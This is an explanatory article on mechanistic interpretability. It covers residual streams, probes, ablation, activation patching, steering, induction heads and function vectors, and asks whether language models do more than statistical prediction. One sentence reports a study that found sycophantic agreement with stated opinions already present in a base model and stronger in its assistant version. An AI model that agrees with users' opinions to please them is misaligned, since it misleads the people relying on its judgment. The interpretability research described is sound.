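# Circuits and linear concept representations in language models, and whether they show more than statistical prediction

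## How a transformer predicts text, and what "more than statistics" could mean

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. Nearly all current models, including those behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, use a design from 2017 called the transformer. Engineers choose the design and the training procedure, but training sets the network's internal numbers, called weights, and nobody writes the rules by which the finished model predicts. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out those rules by examining the network's internals. Researchers have found components that continue repeated patterns, directions in the network's internal space that correspond to concepts, and intermediate steps that never appear in the output.

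People disagree about whether such structures go beyond statistical prediction, partly because they mean different things by "statistical". Every trained language model is statistical in the sense that training minimises its prediction error on text. This doesn't tell us how the model arrives at a prediction, so the substantive question is what kind of computation it uses.

### The training objective

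Models process text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary being next. In training, the penalty for each prediction, called the loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Suppose the text is "The city of Paris is in France", and after "in" the model gives "France" a probability of 0.25. The loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, and at 0.01 it would be 4.61. An optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average loss. The objective rewards grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning only so far as they improve the prediction. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*,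 Nguyen (2024) trained a transformer with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written children's stories. Its loss on text outside the training set was about 1.11 nats, equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of one third.

### One token's path through the network

When a transformer processes the unfinished sentence "The city of Paris is in", it first replaces each token, including the last one, "in", with a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. This step is called the embedding. The vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. The residual stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

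*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and adds a result back, while the stream itself does no processing. If h is the vector entering a layer, the attention heads first add their output to give h′ = h + Attn(h), and the MLP neurons then add theirs to give h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). Both formulas leave out a rescaling step. Because every component only adds to the stream, the final vector is the original embedding plus all the components' outputs, and researchers can ask what each one contributed.

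Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. Each head computes three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value, from the residual stream at each position. The match between the query at "in" and the key at "Paris" determines how strongly the head attends from "in" back to "Paris". The head converts these matches into weights that sum to one, averages the values with those weights, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at "in". A head could therefore bring information about Paris to "in", where the model can use it.

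Queries and keys determine where a head attends, and values and the output transformation separately determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues found that this separation causes errors in very small models. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it copies from "keep" cannot depend on whether the current token is "in" or "at".

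The MLP layers work on each position separately. Each layer multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function (one common choice turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers in the middle are the MLP neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) associate these layers with transforming information and retrieving stored facts. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at "in" into one score per vocabulary token. A final step converts the scores into probabilities, including one for "France".

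A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Heads and neurons are convenient components to use because the architecture already defines them, but they need not be the natural units. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that individual neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things.

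### Four ways of looking inside

A probe is a small predictor, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations, the values the model computes internally on a given input. They collect activations for many labelled sentences, fit the probe to some and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) makes the same distinction between the availability of information and its causal use. Later layers may ignore the property, or the probe may have learned a correlate, such as word frequency when the target was part of speech. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, adds that more complicated probes may infer features that the network itself never uses. One safeguard is to train a second probe on the same activations with random labels.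 If it does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy is poor evidence about the model.

Ablation removes a component or a direction, by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input, and measures what gets worse. A drop in performance shows that the component mattered, but it may also have mattered if performance holds up, because other components often appear to make up for the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on to repair the damage. They studied four assistant models judging statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then weakened these neurons' signal gradually instead of deleting it. Of 81 downstream neurons and directions, 68 responded linearly, and 52 of those also opposed the key neurons'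 signal in the undisturbed model. Weakening the signal reduces this opposition, which looks like repair. The result of a single ablation thus depends on how large a disturbance the replacement value causes, and for zero and average values that varies from prompt to prompt.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, recorded a model's activations on a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France". They then reran the false statement, replacing the activation at one layer and token position with its value from the true run. If this moved the model's verdict from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", the verdict depended on information at that location. They repeated the test at every layer and position, and the strong effects clustered at the city,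 the country and the final token. Patching locates such information, but it doesn't show how the model computed it or whether it also travels by other routes.

Steering adds a concept direction v to the model's activations h while it runs, giving h + αv, where α is the strength. Researchers often take v to be the average activation on inputs that have the concept minus the average on inputs that lack it. A predictable change in the output is evidence that the direction has causal influence. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more than that, because the added vector may shift several concepts at once or reach the output by an unintended path, and a direction that works on one sort of text may fail on another.

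Much of the argument in this field depends on the difference between information that is present in the activations and information that the model uses. Amnesic probing tests for both. Researchers train a probe with direction w, subtract from each activation its component along w, and check whether the model's own performance drops. If it does, the model was using something that lay along w, though imperfect removal can also damage neighbouring concepts. If it does not, the model may still hold the same information elsewhere.

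Claims about circuits must pass two similar tests. Removing the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and the behaviour should survive when researchers overwrite everything outside the circuit. Few claims fully pass both tests. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit usually explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

### Three things "statistical prediction" can mean

The claim that language models only do statistics groups together computations that have little in common. A familiar version is the "stochastic parrots" argument that the models recombine word sequences without regard to meaning.

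The crudest form of statistical prediction is frequency look-up. To estimate the probability of a given next word, an n-gram model counts how often that word follows the last few words in the training text, and divides by how often those last few words appear. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how far such simple quantities account for what neural models predict. They took 1,418 snapshots of models at different points in training, the largest with 12 billion weights, and tested them on sentences absent from all the models' training data. Their three predictors were a word's overall frequency, its probability given the previous four words, and the similarity between its static word embedding (one fixed vector per word, learned from which words occur together) and those of the words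 before it. At an early peak in training, a weighted sum of the three explained 86–98% of the variance in the log-probabilities that the models gave to words. The fit then dropped, most in the largest models, which were already beginning to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Even in the largest models, the three predictors still explained at least half of the variance.

This agreement is weaker evidence for look-up than it seems, because any good predictor will often favor frequent continuations and so match the counts, however it works. Nguyen found a related limit with a more flexible set of rules. Each rule keeps some of the recent tokens, drops others, and treats others as wildcards, then uses the training counts to make a prediction. For each context, Nguyen picked the rule that came closest to the transformer's output. That rule's top choice matched the transformer's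 in 79% of cases on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia. Nguyen calls this a description rather than an explanation, because the rule is chosen after the model has made its prediction. The largest set has 378 rules, and determining which one fits a given context is itself a computation on the context, which the counts leave out.

Fixed association lets a model make predictions that it could not make from counts alone. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives the example "We are going to the shelter to adopt a". If "cat" never followed these words in training, a plain table of counts provides no basis for predicting it, even if similar words did follow them. A model that represents words as vectors and computes its prediction from the vectors generalises to sentences that were not in its training data, because similar words have similar vectors. But the associations are the same whatever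 the passage is about, and the example model still uses only a window of n words. In the regressions of Michaelov and colleagues, similarity to the context still predicted the models' output after they controlled for frequency and five-word sequences, so transformers behave at least partly as though they used fixed association too.

Inference from context is different because the model works out something the text does not state, or runs a procedure on the text, and predicts from the result. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) made this idea precise with artificial data. For example, a source might emit 0, then 1, then a random bit, over and over. The hidden variable is the source's place in this cycle. An observer who sees "01" can be certain that the random bit is next, because only the fixed 0 and 1 can produce that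 sequence. An observer who sees "10" cannot tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 is next. Both observers should give even odds for the next bit, but they have different beliefs about the source and so make different forecasts further ahead. The observer who saw "01" can be certain that the bit after next will be 0, while the other cannot.

A model that kept only what the next prediction requires could treat "01" and "10" alike. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two more complex sources, only to predict the next token. Using linear regression, they found the ideal observer's beliefs in the residual stream for both sources. One source had 36 distinct belief states, many of which called for identical next-token predictions. For that source, distances between the model's internal representations closely tracked distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit)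 but poorly tracked distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that the same geometry appears in recurrent networks, an older design. The regression is a probe, so it gives evidence that the beliefs are present in the model, not that the model uses them. The sources also had only a handful of hidden states each, making them much simpler than whatever produces ordinary English.

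The same training objective can produce any of these computations. Elhage and colleagues showed this by varying the number of attention layers in tiny transformers without MLP layers. With no attention layers, the model predicts the next token from the current one alone, so at best it reproduces the frequencies of word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer, the attention heads add tables of patterns in which an earlier word and the current word together make a third more likely. With two layers, heads can use the output of earlier heads, and the model develops induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the context. Elhage and colleagues liken the two-layer model to a program running an algorithm, and the one-layer model to a set of look-up tables.

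The three computations mostly lead to the same predictions on everyday text, so tests on unusual text are more informative. Frequency look-up has no counts to use when the training data contain no matching sequence. Fixed association also fails on a string of random tokens that repeats halfway through, because no token in it has a learned tie to its neighbour. A model that predicts the second half correctly must be running some procedure on the first. To test for hidden variables, researchers can keep the same words but change the situation they describe. For example, "Ann gave Bob the key" and "Bob gave Ann the key" contain the same words, but a different person ends up with the key.

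Good behaviour on such tests does not identify the mechanism. The evidence is stronger if a probe also finds the variable in the activations, and if intervening on them by patching or steering changes the predictions as they would change if the variable really had a different value. An intervention alone is not enough, because intervening on a fixed association also changes the output. Finding one kind of computation does not rule out the others, and a single model may well use all three in the same sentence.

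### Base models and assistants

Developers make most of the models that people talk to by taking a base model, trained only to predict text, and training it further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Many recent findings come from these assistants, and a structure found in one could come from either stage of training. Only structures already present in the base model are evidence of what text prediction alone produces.

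Du and colleagues ran their patching experiment on a base Llama model and its assistant version, and the maps of influential locations correlated at 0.98 or higher on every dataset. Activations patched from the base model into the assistant nearly always worked, while those patched from the assistant into the base model often failed, so further training seems to keep the old representations of facts and add new ones. The direction that separates true from false statements also stayed much the same, but the direction that governs refusing harmful requests changed more.

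*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the base model already has the mechanism for agreeing with a stated opinion, and that it is stronger in the assistant. The ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the assistant. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) reports that instruction training changes how models process repeated information, so findings about repetition in an assistant may not apply to text prediction. Researchers can check this by running the experiment on the base model too, as Ahmad and colleagues did with their counterweights, which responded in the same way there.

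## Induction heads: continuing a pattern from the context

A reader who meets "Mr Dursley" at the start of a novel will half expect "Dursley" the next time "Mr" appears, even if the name was new to them. Transformers can do something similar with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in 2021 in the two-layer attention-only models described earlier.

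### How two heads continue a pattern

In the text A B C D A, each letter stands for a token. To predict that B comes next, the model uses two attention heads in different layers.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. It attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there. At B, it adds a mark to the residual stream that means "the token before this one was A". In the same way, C gets a mark for B, D gets one for C, and the second A gets one for D.

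The induction head sits in a later layer. At the second A, it computes a query that matches the mark for A, which only B carries. Suppose this match gives B a score of 6, while the other four positions (the first A, C, D and the second A itself) score 0. The head turns each score s into eˢ and divides by the total. Since e⁶ is about 403 and e⁰ is 1, B gets a weight of 403/407, or about 0.99, and each of the others gets 1/407. The head therefore copies almost entirely information about B to the second A, which raises the score of the token B in the final prediction. If all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary were otherwise tied, adding 12 to B's score would raise its probability from 0.002% to about 76%.

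The induction head depends on the previous-token head for its keys. Let xⱼ be the embedding of the token at position j, and let P be the matrix through which the previous-token head copies. After the earlier layer, the residual stream at j contains xⱼ + P xⱼ₋₁. If the induction head computes queries with a matrix W_Q and keys with a matrix W_K, the score from the current position i to position j is roughly

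(W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) + (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K P xⱼ₋₁).

The left term compares the current token with the token at j. The right term compares the current token with the token before j. This second term dominates in an induction head and is large when the two tokens are the same. Researchers call this key composition because one head's output becomes part of another head's key. Without an earlier head, the right term would vanish and the score could not depend on what came before j. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that this is why ordinary one-layer transformers do not form induction heads.

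Removing the previous-token heads directly tests whether an induction head depends on them. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports that removing both previous-token heads in a small language model cut one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01.

The circuit can also produce the same behaviour with the earlier head supplying the induction head's query, instead of its key as in key composition. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that adds information about each token's position to the residual stream. There, an earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies the first A's position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to B.

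### Recognising an induction head

Working out a circuit from the weights is practical only in very small models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior. They tested heads on a sequence of random tokens, repeated once, so that associations learned in training would not help the model predict the next token.

The prefix-matching score measures how much the head attends to the token that came right after the current token's earlier occurrence. If the sequence has n tokens and a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j, the score is the average of a(i, i − n + 1) over all positions i in the second copy. With n = 50, position 51 holds the same token as position 1, so the score includes the attention from position 51 to position 2. A perfect induction head would score 1.

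The copying score measures whether the head raises the probability of the token it attends to. Multiplying the head's output by the unembedding matrix gives its direct contribution to each token's logit. The copying score compares the positive contribution to the attended token with the contributions to the other tokens in the sequence. It leaves out any influence that passes through later layers, so a head can score poorly and still help with the prediction.

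Heads in real models only partly fit the idealised description. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a replication alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues. The Redwood team replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating each head these versions recovered. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99% of the loss. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches (or to the first token, where there was no match) recovered about 65%. Letting the idealised head also match on the last two tokens recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

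### How much in-context learning the heads explain

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including versions that match similar rather than identical tokens, might account for most in-context learning in large models. They defined in-context learning broadly, as predicting tokens late in a text better than early ones, and measured it by the difference in loss between the 50th token and the 500th. They studied 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion weights, and gave six lines of evidence for their proposal.

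Olsson and colleagues got their clearest result from ablation. In models of up to six layers, they removed attention heads one at a time, at many points in training, while holding the attention patterns of the remaining heads fixed. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. This inference is fairly safe because the output of an attention-only model is nearly a sum of separate contributions from its heads. In models with MLP layers, ablating a head also disturbs the neurons that receive its output, so the resulting drop in in-context learning is a less reliable measure of the head's importance. They did not ablate heads in their large models, partly because the compute required grows faster than model size.

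They also changed the architecture to make "smeared key" models, in which each head's key at position j is the mixture s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁, and the model learns the proportion s. This gives every head direct access to the previous token, so induction no longer needs two layers. One-layer models with this change developed the large improvement in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models never show, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The result suggests that induction is enough to produce the improvement, but it doesn't show whether larger models also use other mechanisms.

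The other causal argument comes from the weight matrices of the two-layer attention-only models. Researchers could trace the matching and copying operations through these matrices and found no other plausible mechanism. Nobody had an equivalent analysis for models with MLP layers.

For large models, the evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning was mainly about timing. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. In the examples that Olsson and colleagues highlight, this happened between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the same period in which induction heads formed. The change produced a visible bump in the overall loss curve. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" when it had already appeared in the text. They became worse at predicting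 the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Induction heads should produce both the improvement and the error.

The coincidence may instead occur because models learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which makes induction and several other mechanisms possible. The large models also had only about 15 saved snapshots each, which makes a coincidence in timing less surprising. After the jump, the in-context learning score stayed close to 0.4 nats for models of every size, although larger models predicted better at every position. Most of their advantage came within the first ten tokens, which this score does not measure.

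The two remaining arguments are weaker. Olsson and colleagues found heads in the 13-billion-weight model that passed the random-token test and also performed more abstract tasks. One attended to the corresponding words while the model translated between English, French and German. Another handled invented categories such as "month, animal" and "colour, fruit", and placed about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. These cases show that induction heads could support broader kinds of learning, but not how often they do. The final argument was that small and large models look alike on all these measurements, so the same mechanism may be at work in both. Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for large ones.

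Later ablations supply some of the missing evidence. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) covers models of up to 3 billion weights. Some gained depth during training by duplicating layers, and others ran the same block of layers repeatedly. Ablating the heads that ranked highest for induction reduced performance on tasks with worked examples in the prompt and increased the loss on tokens late in the context. Both effects were larger in these models than in a conventional one. Function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task, also mattered. Induction heads therefore have a causal role in models well beyond toy scale, though how much they contribute depends on how the model was built.

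### Why the heads appear suddenly

One explanation for the abrupt change is that the circuit has several parts, each of little use without the others. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested this on two-layer attention-only transformers. Each input contained two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image of one of the same characters. The labels changed from one input to the next, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label. Accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time because the model had learned to choose one of the two labels in the input, but not which was right. It then rose quickly to 99.99%.

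Singh and colleagues set parts of the computation to their finished form from the start of training, a technique they call clamping, and watched how the rest developed. They concluded that three parts interact:

- the previous-token head, which attends one position back and copies what is there
- the match between the induction head's query and the right key
- the copying of the attended label to the output

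When researchers clamped everything except the copying step, the loss fell smoothly. Training the matching step alone also produced little plateau. The sudden drop in loss returned when several parts had to develop together.

Their toy model, reduced here to single numbers, shows why. Suppose training must make the product abc equal 1, with loss ½(1 − abc)², and all three numbers start at 0.1. The slope that drives a upwards is (1 − abc)bc, or about 0.01. If b and c were already 1, the slope would be 0.9, about 90 times steeper. Training is therefore slow while all three numbers are small and speeds up sharply as they grow.

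The same experiments show why ablating one head can be misleading. All eight heads in the second layer had some induction behaviour. Removing the strongest head left accuracy at about 98%, and so did removing the other seven and keeping only the strongest. The first result alone could therefore make the strongest head seem unimportant. The heads add to one another's effect, and a model with only one of them can still learn the task, but more slowly.

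Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, argue that the previous-token part can appear abruptly even by itself. They analysed a single attention layer that learns to output the token before each position. They model its attention pattern as a mixture of equal attention to every position and attention to the previous position only. They then calculate the most probable mixture for a given number of training sequences, weighing how well each mixture fits the data against how likely random weights are to produce it.

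With little data, equal attention is more probable. As the data increase, a separate solution close to pure previous-token attention becomes more likely, and at around 300 sequences it becomes the more probable of the two. The most probable pattern then jumps from one to the other without passing through the mixtures in between. Networks trained in the ordinary way showed a matching drop in loss. With linear attention, which leaves out the exponential step, the pattern emerged gradually. The theory covers only half of the induction circuit, and its transition depends on the amount of data rather than on training time. It also cannot be the whole explanation, because Singh and colleagues still saw a sudden change after giving their model a perfect previous-token attention pattern from the start.

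In language models, the timing turns out to be predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes B (the number of sequences in each update of the weights) and context sizes C (the number of tokens in each sequence). The number of updates before induction heads emerged was close to

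U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

For updates of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences per update, the heads need only about 780 updates but around 400 million tokens. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference.

Whether induction heads form depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues varied two quantities in artificial data based on real word-pair statistics. Frequency is how often a token A recurs after an earlier A B, and reliability is how often B then follows again. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Induction heads formed when A recurred at 10% of positions and B followed 90% of the time. They did not form when A recurred at 90% of positions and B followed 10% of the time,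 even though repeated pairs complete at 9% of positions in both cases. With such low reliability, copying the earlier continuation would usually be wrong.

Repetition alone did not produce induction heads either. When the artificial source generated each token independently of the previous one, no head scored well on prefix matching, even at the highest rates of repetition, although other measures showed partial induction in some models. On natural text, the heads did not form when the context was 16 tokens or shorter. Shorter contexts contain fewer repeated pairs, and reducing the repetition directly also weakened the heads. Training to predict text therefore produces induction heads because real text repeats itself reliably enough for copying to improve predictions.

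The circuit is also useful outside the model that learned it. *What Survives the Reset* examined models trained briefly on natural language before their main training. It reports that transplanting only the induction circuit into an untrained model recovered about 80% of the full benefit of this preliminary training, measured after 30 million words of main training. The benefit faded as main training continued. After 10 million words, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was 45% lower than in a model that started from random weights, but after 300 million words it was only 1% lower, by which time the other model had learned what it needed from the data.

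### An n-gram model of the prompt

If B followed A twice in the prompt and C followed it once, a good predictor should give some probability to both instead of just copying whichever came last. An attention head can account for both because it averages over every position it attends to. If it gives all the matches equal weight, its output reflects how often each token followed A. The head then works like an n-gram model, except that the counts come from the prompt instead of the training data.

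Longer contexts are more informative, but plain counts provide little or no evidence about what follows a context that has occurred only once before, or never. Classical n-gram models address this with smoothing, which blends in evidence from shorter contexts and reserves some probability for continuations not yet seen. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) show in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* that the induction circuit can do both.

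D'Angelo and colleagues used Markov chains, artificial sources in which the next token depends only on the last k tokens. Each sequence came from a new chain with its own probabilities, so a model had to estimate them from the sequence itself. They proved that a two-layer attention circuit can do this by comparing the last k tokens with the k tokens before each earlier position. The circuit gives each position a weight of e^(βr), where r is the number of places in which the two agree. The estimated probability of a token is the share of the total weight that falls on positions where that token appears.

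For example, let k = 2 and β = 2. Suppose one earlier context matches in both places and is followed by C, three match in one place and are followed by D, and six match in neither and are followed by E. The weights are e⁴ ≈ 54.6 for the full match, e² ≈ 7.4 for each partial match and 1 for each of the rest, totaling 82.8. The circuit therefore gives C a probability of 66%, D 27% and E 7%. Strict counting of full matches would give C 100%, based on a single case. The larger β is, the closer the circuit comes to strict counting.

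This resembles Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a standard method that mixes predictions from contexts of different lengths. The classical method mixes them in fixed proportions, while the circuit's proportions depend on the sequence. If there is no full match, the circuit relies on partial matches. Unlike the classical method, it also counts matches that skip a token.

Many models place a special token at the start of every text, which can provide the other kind of smoothing. If the head always gives some attention to the start token, and that token contributes equally to all predictions, this adds a constant to every count. In the example, with a vocabulary of five tokens, a start-token weight of 10 would add 2 to each count. C would fall to 61%, and the two tokens that had never appeared as continuations would get about 2% each instead of zero.

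The proof shows what the circuit can compute. To check what trained models do, D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers, including standard ones with MLP layers, on chains with five tokens and k = 2. In one set of chains, the probabilities for different contexts were unrelated, and the best possible predictor for these chains adds a constant to each count. Trained models with a start token performed almost as well as this predictor. In the other set, contexts with the same most recent token had similar probabilities, and the models did better than any predictor that adds a fixed constant. In these models, the earlier heads copied the tokens one and two places back, and the later head spread its attention over full and partial matches, as the theory predicts. Real text is far more varied than these chains, but the Redwood team recovered extra performance with two-token matches,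 which suggests that heads trained on text also use longer contexts.

The n-gram rules described earlier, which Nguyen compared with transformers, used counts from the training data, not the prompt. The comparison also showed signs that transformers fall back on shorter contexts much as classical models do. Predictions tended to fit a rule closely when models from different training runs gave similar outputs, even if the context was rare. Nguyen explicitly left out in-context learning. Rules based on training counts miss induction, among other things, because those counts don't include a name's recent appearance in the current prompt.

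Induction heads can continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, which frequency look-up and fixed association cannot do, so they rule out the simplest version of the claim that language models only do statistics. But their procedure is still statistical, because it estimates what comes next from what followed the same token earlier in the context. The basic circuit works without information about who Mrs Potter is, so it wrongly favours "Dursley" after "Mrs". Tests on Markov chains cannot show more than good estimation, because the task only requires estimating probabilities.

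## In-context learning beyond literal copying

Given the prompt "France → Paris, Spain → Madrid, Japan →", a language model can answer "Tokyo". Researchers call this ability few-shot learning, because the model solves a task from a few examples. The basic induction circuit cannot produce this answer, because "Tokyo" appears nowhere in the prompt. It would match the last arrow with the earlier ones and favour the tokens that came after them, "Paris" and "Madrid". Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) suggest in *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* that the model infers the task from the examples and then applies it to the new input.

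### Function vectors

If a model infers the task, it should represent that task separately from the particular examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for such a representation using prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green". They ended the prompt with a dummy query, "Plum →", and recorded the residual stream at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the activation at the arrow with the recorded one, so that vector was the only source of information about the examples. On 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, seven models kept around 80–90% of their usual few-shot accuracy. With neither the examples nor the vector, they reached only 10–20%.

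The vector can also outweigh examples in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of moving to the next letter of the alphabet ("a → b"), but inserted the vector for capitalising letters. The model capitalised the query in 77% of cases.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. Their procedure was:

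1. For each task and each head, average the head's output at the end of many few-shot prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. Then substitute the average from step 1 for one head's output, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
3. Take the heads with the largest effects across all tasks and add up their averages for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.

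In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, Todd and colleagues built a vector from ten of the 448 heads and added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. With no examples in the prompt, this raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. For the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These averages include only queries that the model could answer when it had ten examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x in 0.3% of cases without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it. These base models were trained only to predict text, so that training was enough to produce the vectors.

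Function vectors seem to do more than make certain words more likely. The vector for plurals does favour plural nouns when researchers pass it directly through the unembedding. But when Todd and colleagues built new vectors that favoured the same top 100 words as the original function vectors, most worked badly. For antonyms, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. A fixed shift between word vectors also cannot explain antonyms. If adding v turned "hot" into "cold" and also "cold" into "hot", adding it twice would change nothing, so v would have to be zero. Function vectors also lose most of their effect when researchers insert them in late layers, which suggests that the vector selects a procedure and later layers carry it out.

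Some function vectors combine by addition. To get the capital of the last country in a list, Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item, added the vector for giving the first item's capital, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. GPT-J answered correctly 60% of the time with this combination, compared with 32% with ten worked examples. The same method failed for translating the last word into French, where accuracy was 6%, compared with 45% with the examples.

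It is less clear how the model computes the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the examples, but describes the mechanism as poorly understood. Minegishi and colleagues studied how a small transformer learns to infer a task. Their three tasks assigned different labels to the same items, and the model had to label an item that was not among its examples. Accuracy rose in jumps:

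- At 30–40%, the model ignored the examples and in effect guessed among the labels that the item could have.
- At about 75%, it also used the example labels, but not the items they belonged to. This helps by elimination: if no two items share a label within a task, a label already taken by another item cannot be the answer.
- At 100%, the first attention layer joined each example item to its label, and the second used these pairs.

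The middle stage may help explain why language models often do well on few-shot tasks even when the example labels are random.

### Which heads few-shot learning depends on

Function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads might, so it is hard to tell which kind a model relies on. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds in 12 base models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. In most models, however, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

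This correlation makes simple ablations misleading. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads in models above 1 billion weights. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop. The difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

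The result differed for the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the improvement in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of ordinary text. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. Olsson and colleagues could therefore be right about the role of induction heads in predicting late tokens, even if these heads contribute little to few-shot accuracy.

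*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) also measured few-shot accuracy, so the choice of measure cannot explain the conflict with its results. In one task, Llama-3-8B had to label four-letter strings "Foo" if they alternated, like "X H X H", and "Bar" otherwise. With ten examples, it was right 91.3% of the time. Removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut this to 59.7%, not far above chance, while removing random heads from the same layers cut it only to 85.9%. A model with 20 billion weights showed the same pattern, with smaller drops.

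Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. The labels "Foo" and "Bar" both appear in Crosbie and Shutova's prompts, so a head can supply the answer by copying the label of a similar example. Yin and Steinhardt say their target answers do not appear in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova also did not exclude heads that scored highly on both measures from their ablations, so some of the drop in performance may have come from losing function-vector heads.

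Crosbie and Shutova also ran a narrower test, keeping the induction heads but blocking their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Accuracy on the alternating strings fell to 65.3%, nearly as low as when the heads were fully removed. But the blocked tokens included the example labels, which function-vector heads also attend to, so this test does not separate induction heads from function-vector heads either. Repeating Yin and Steinhardt's ablations on Crosbie and Shutova's tasks would show how much each difference matters.

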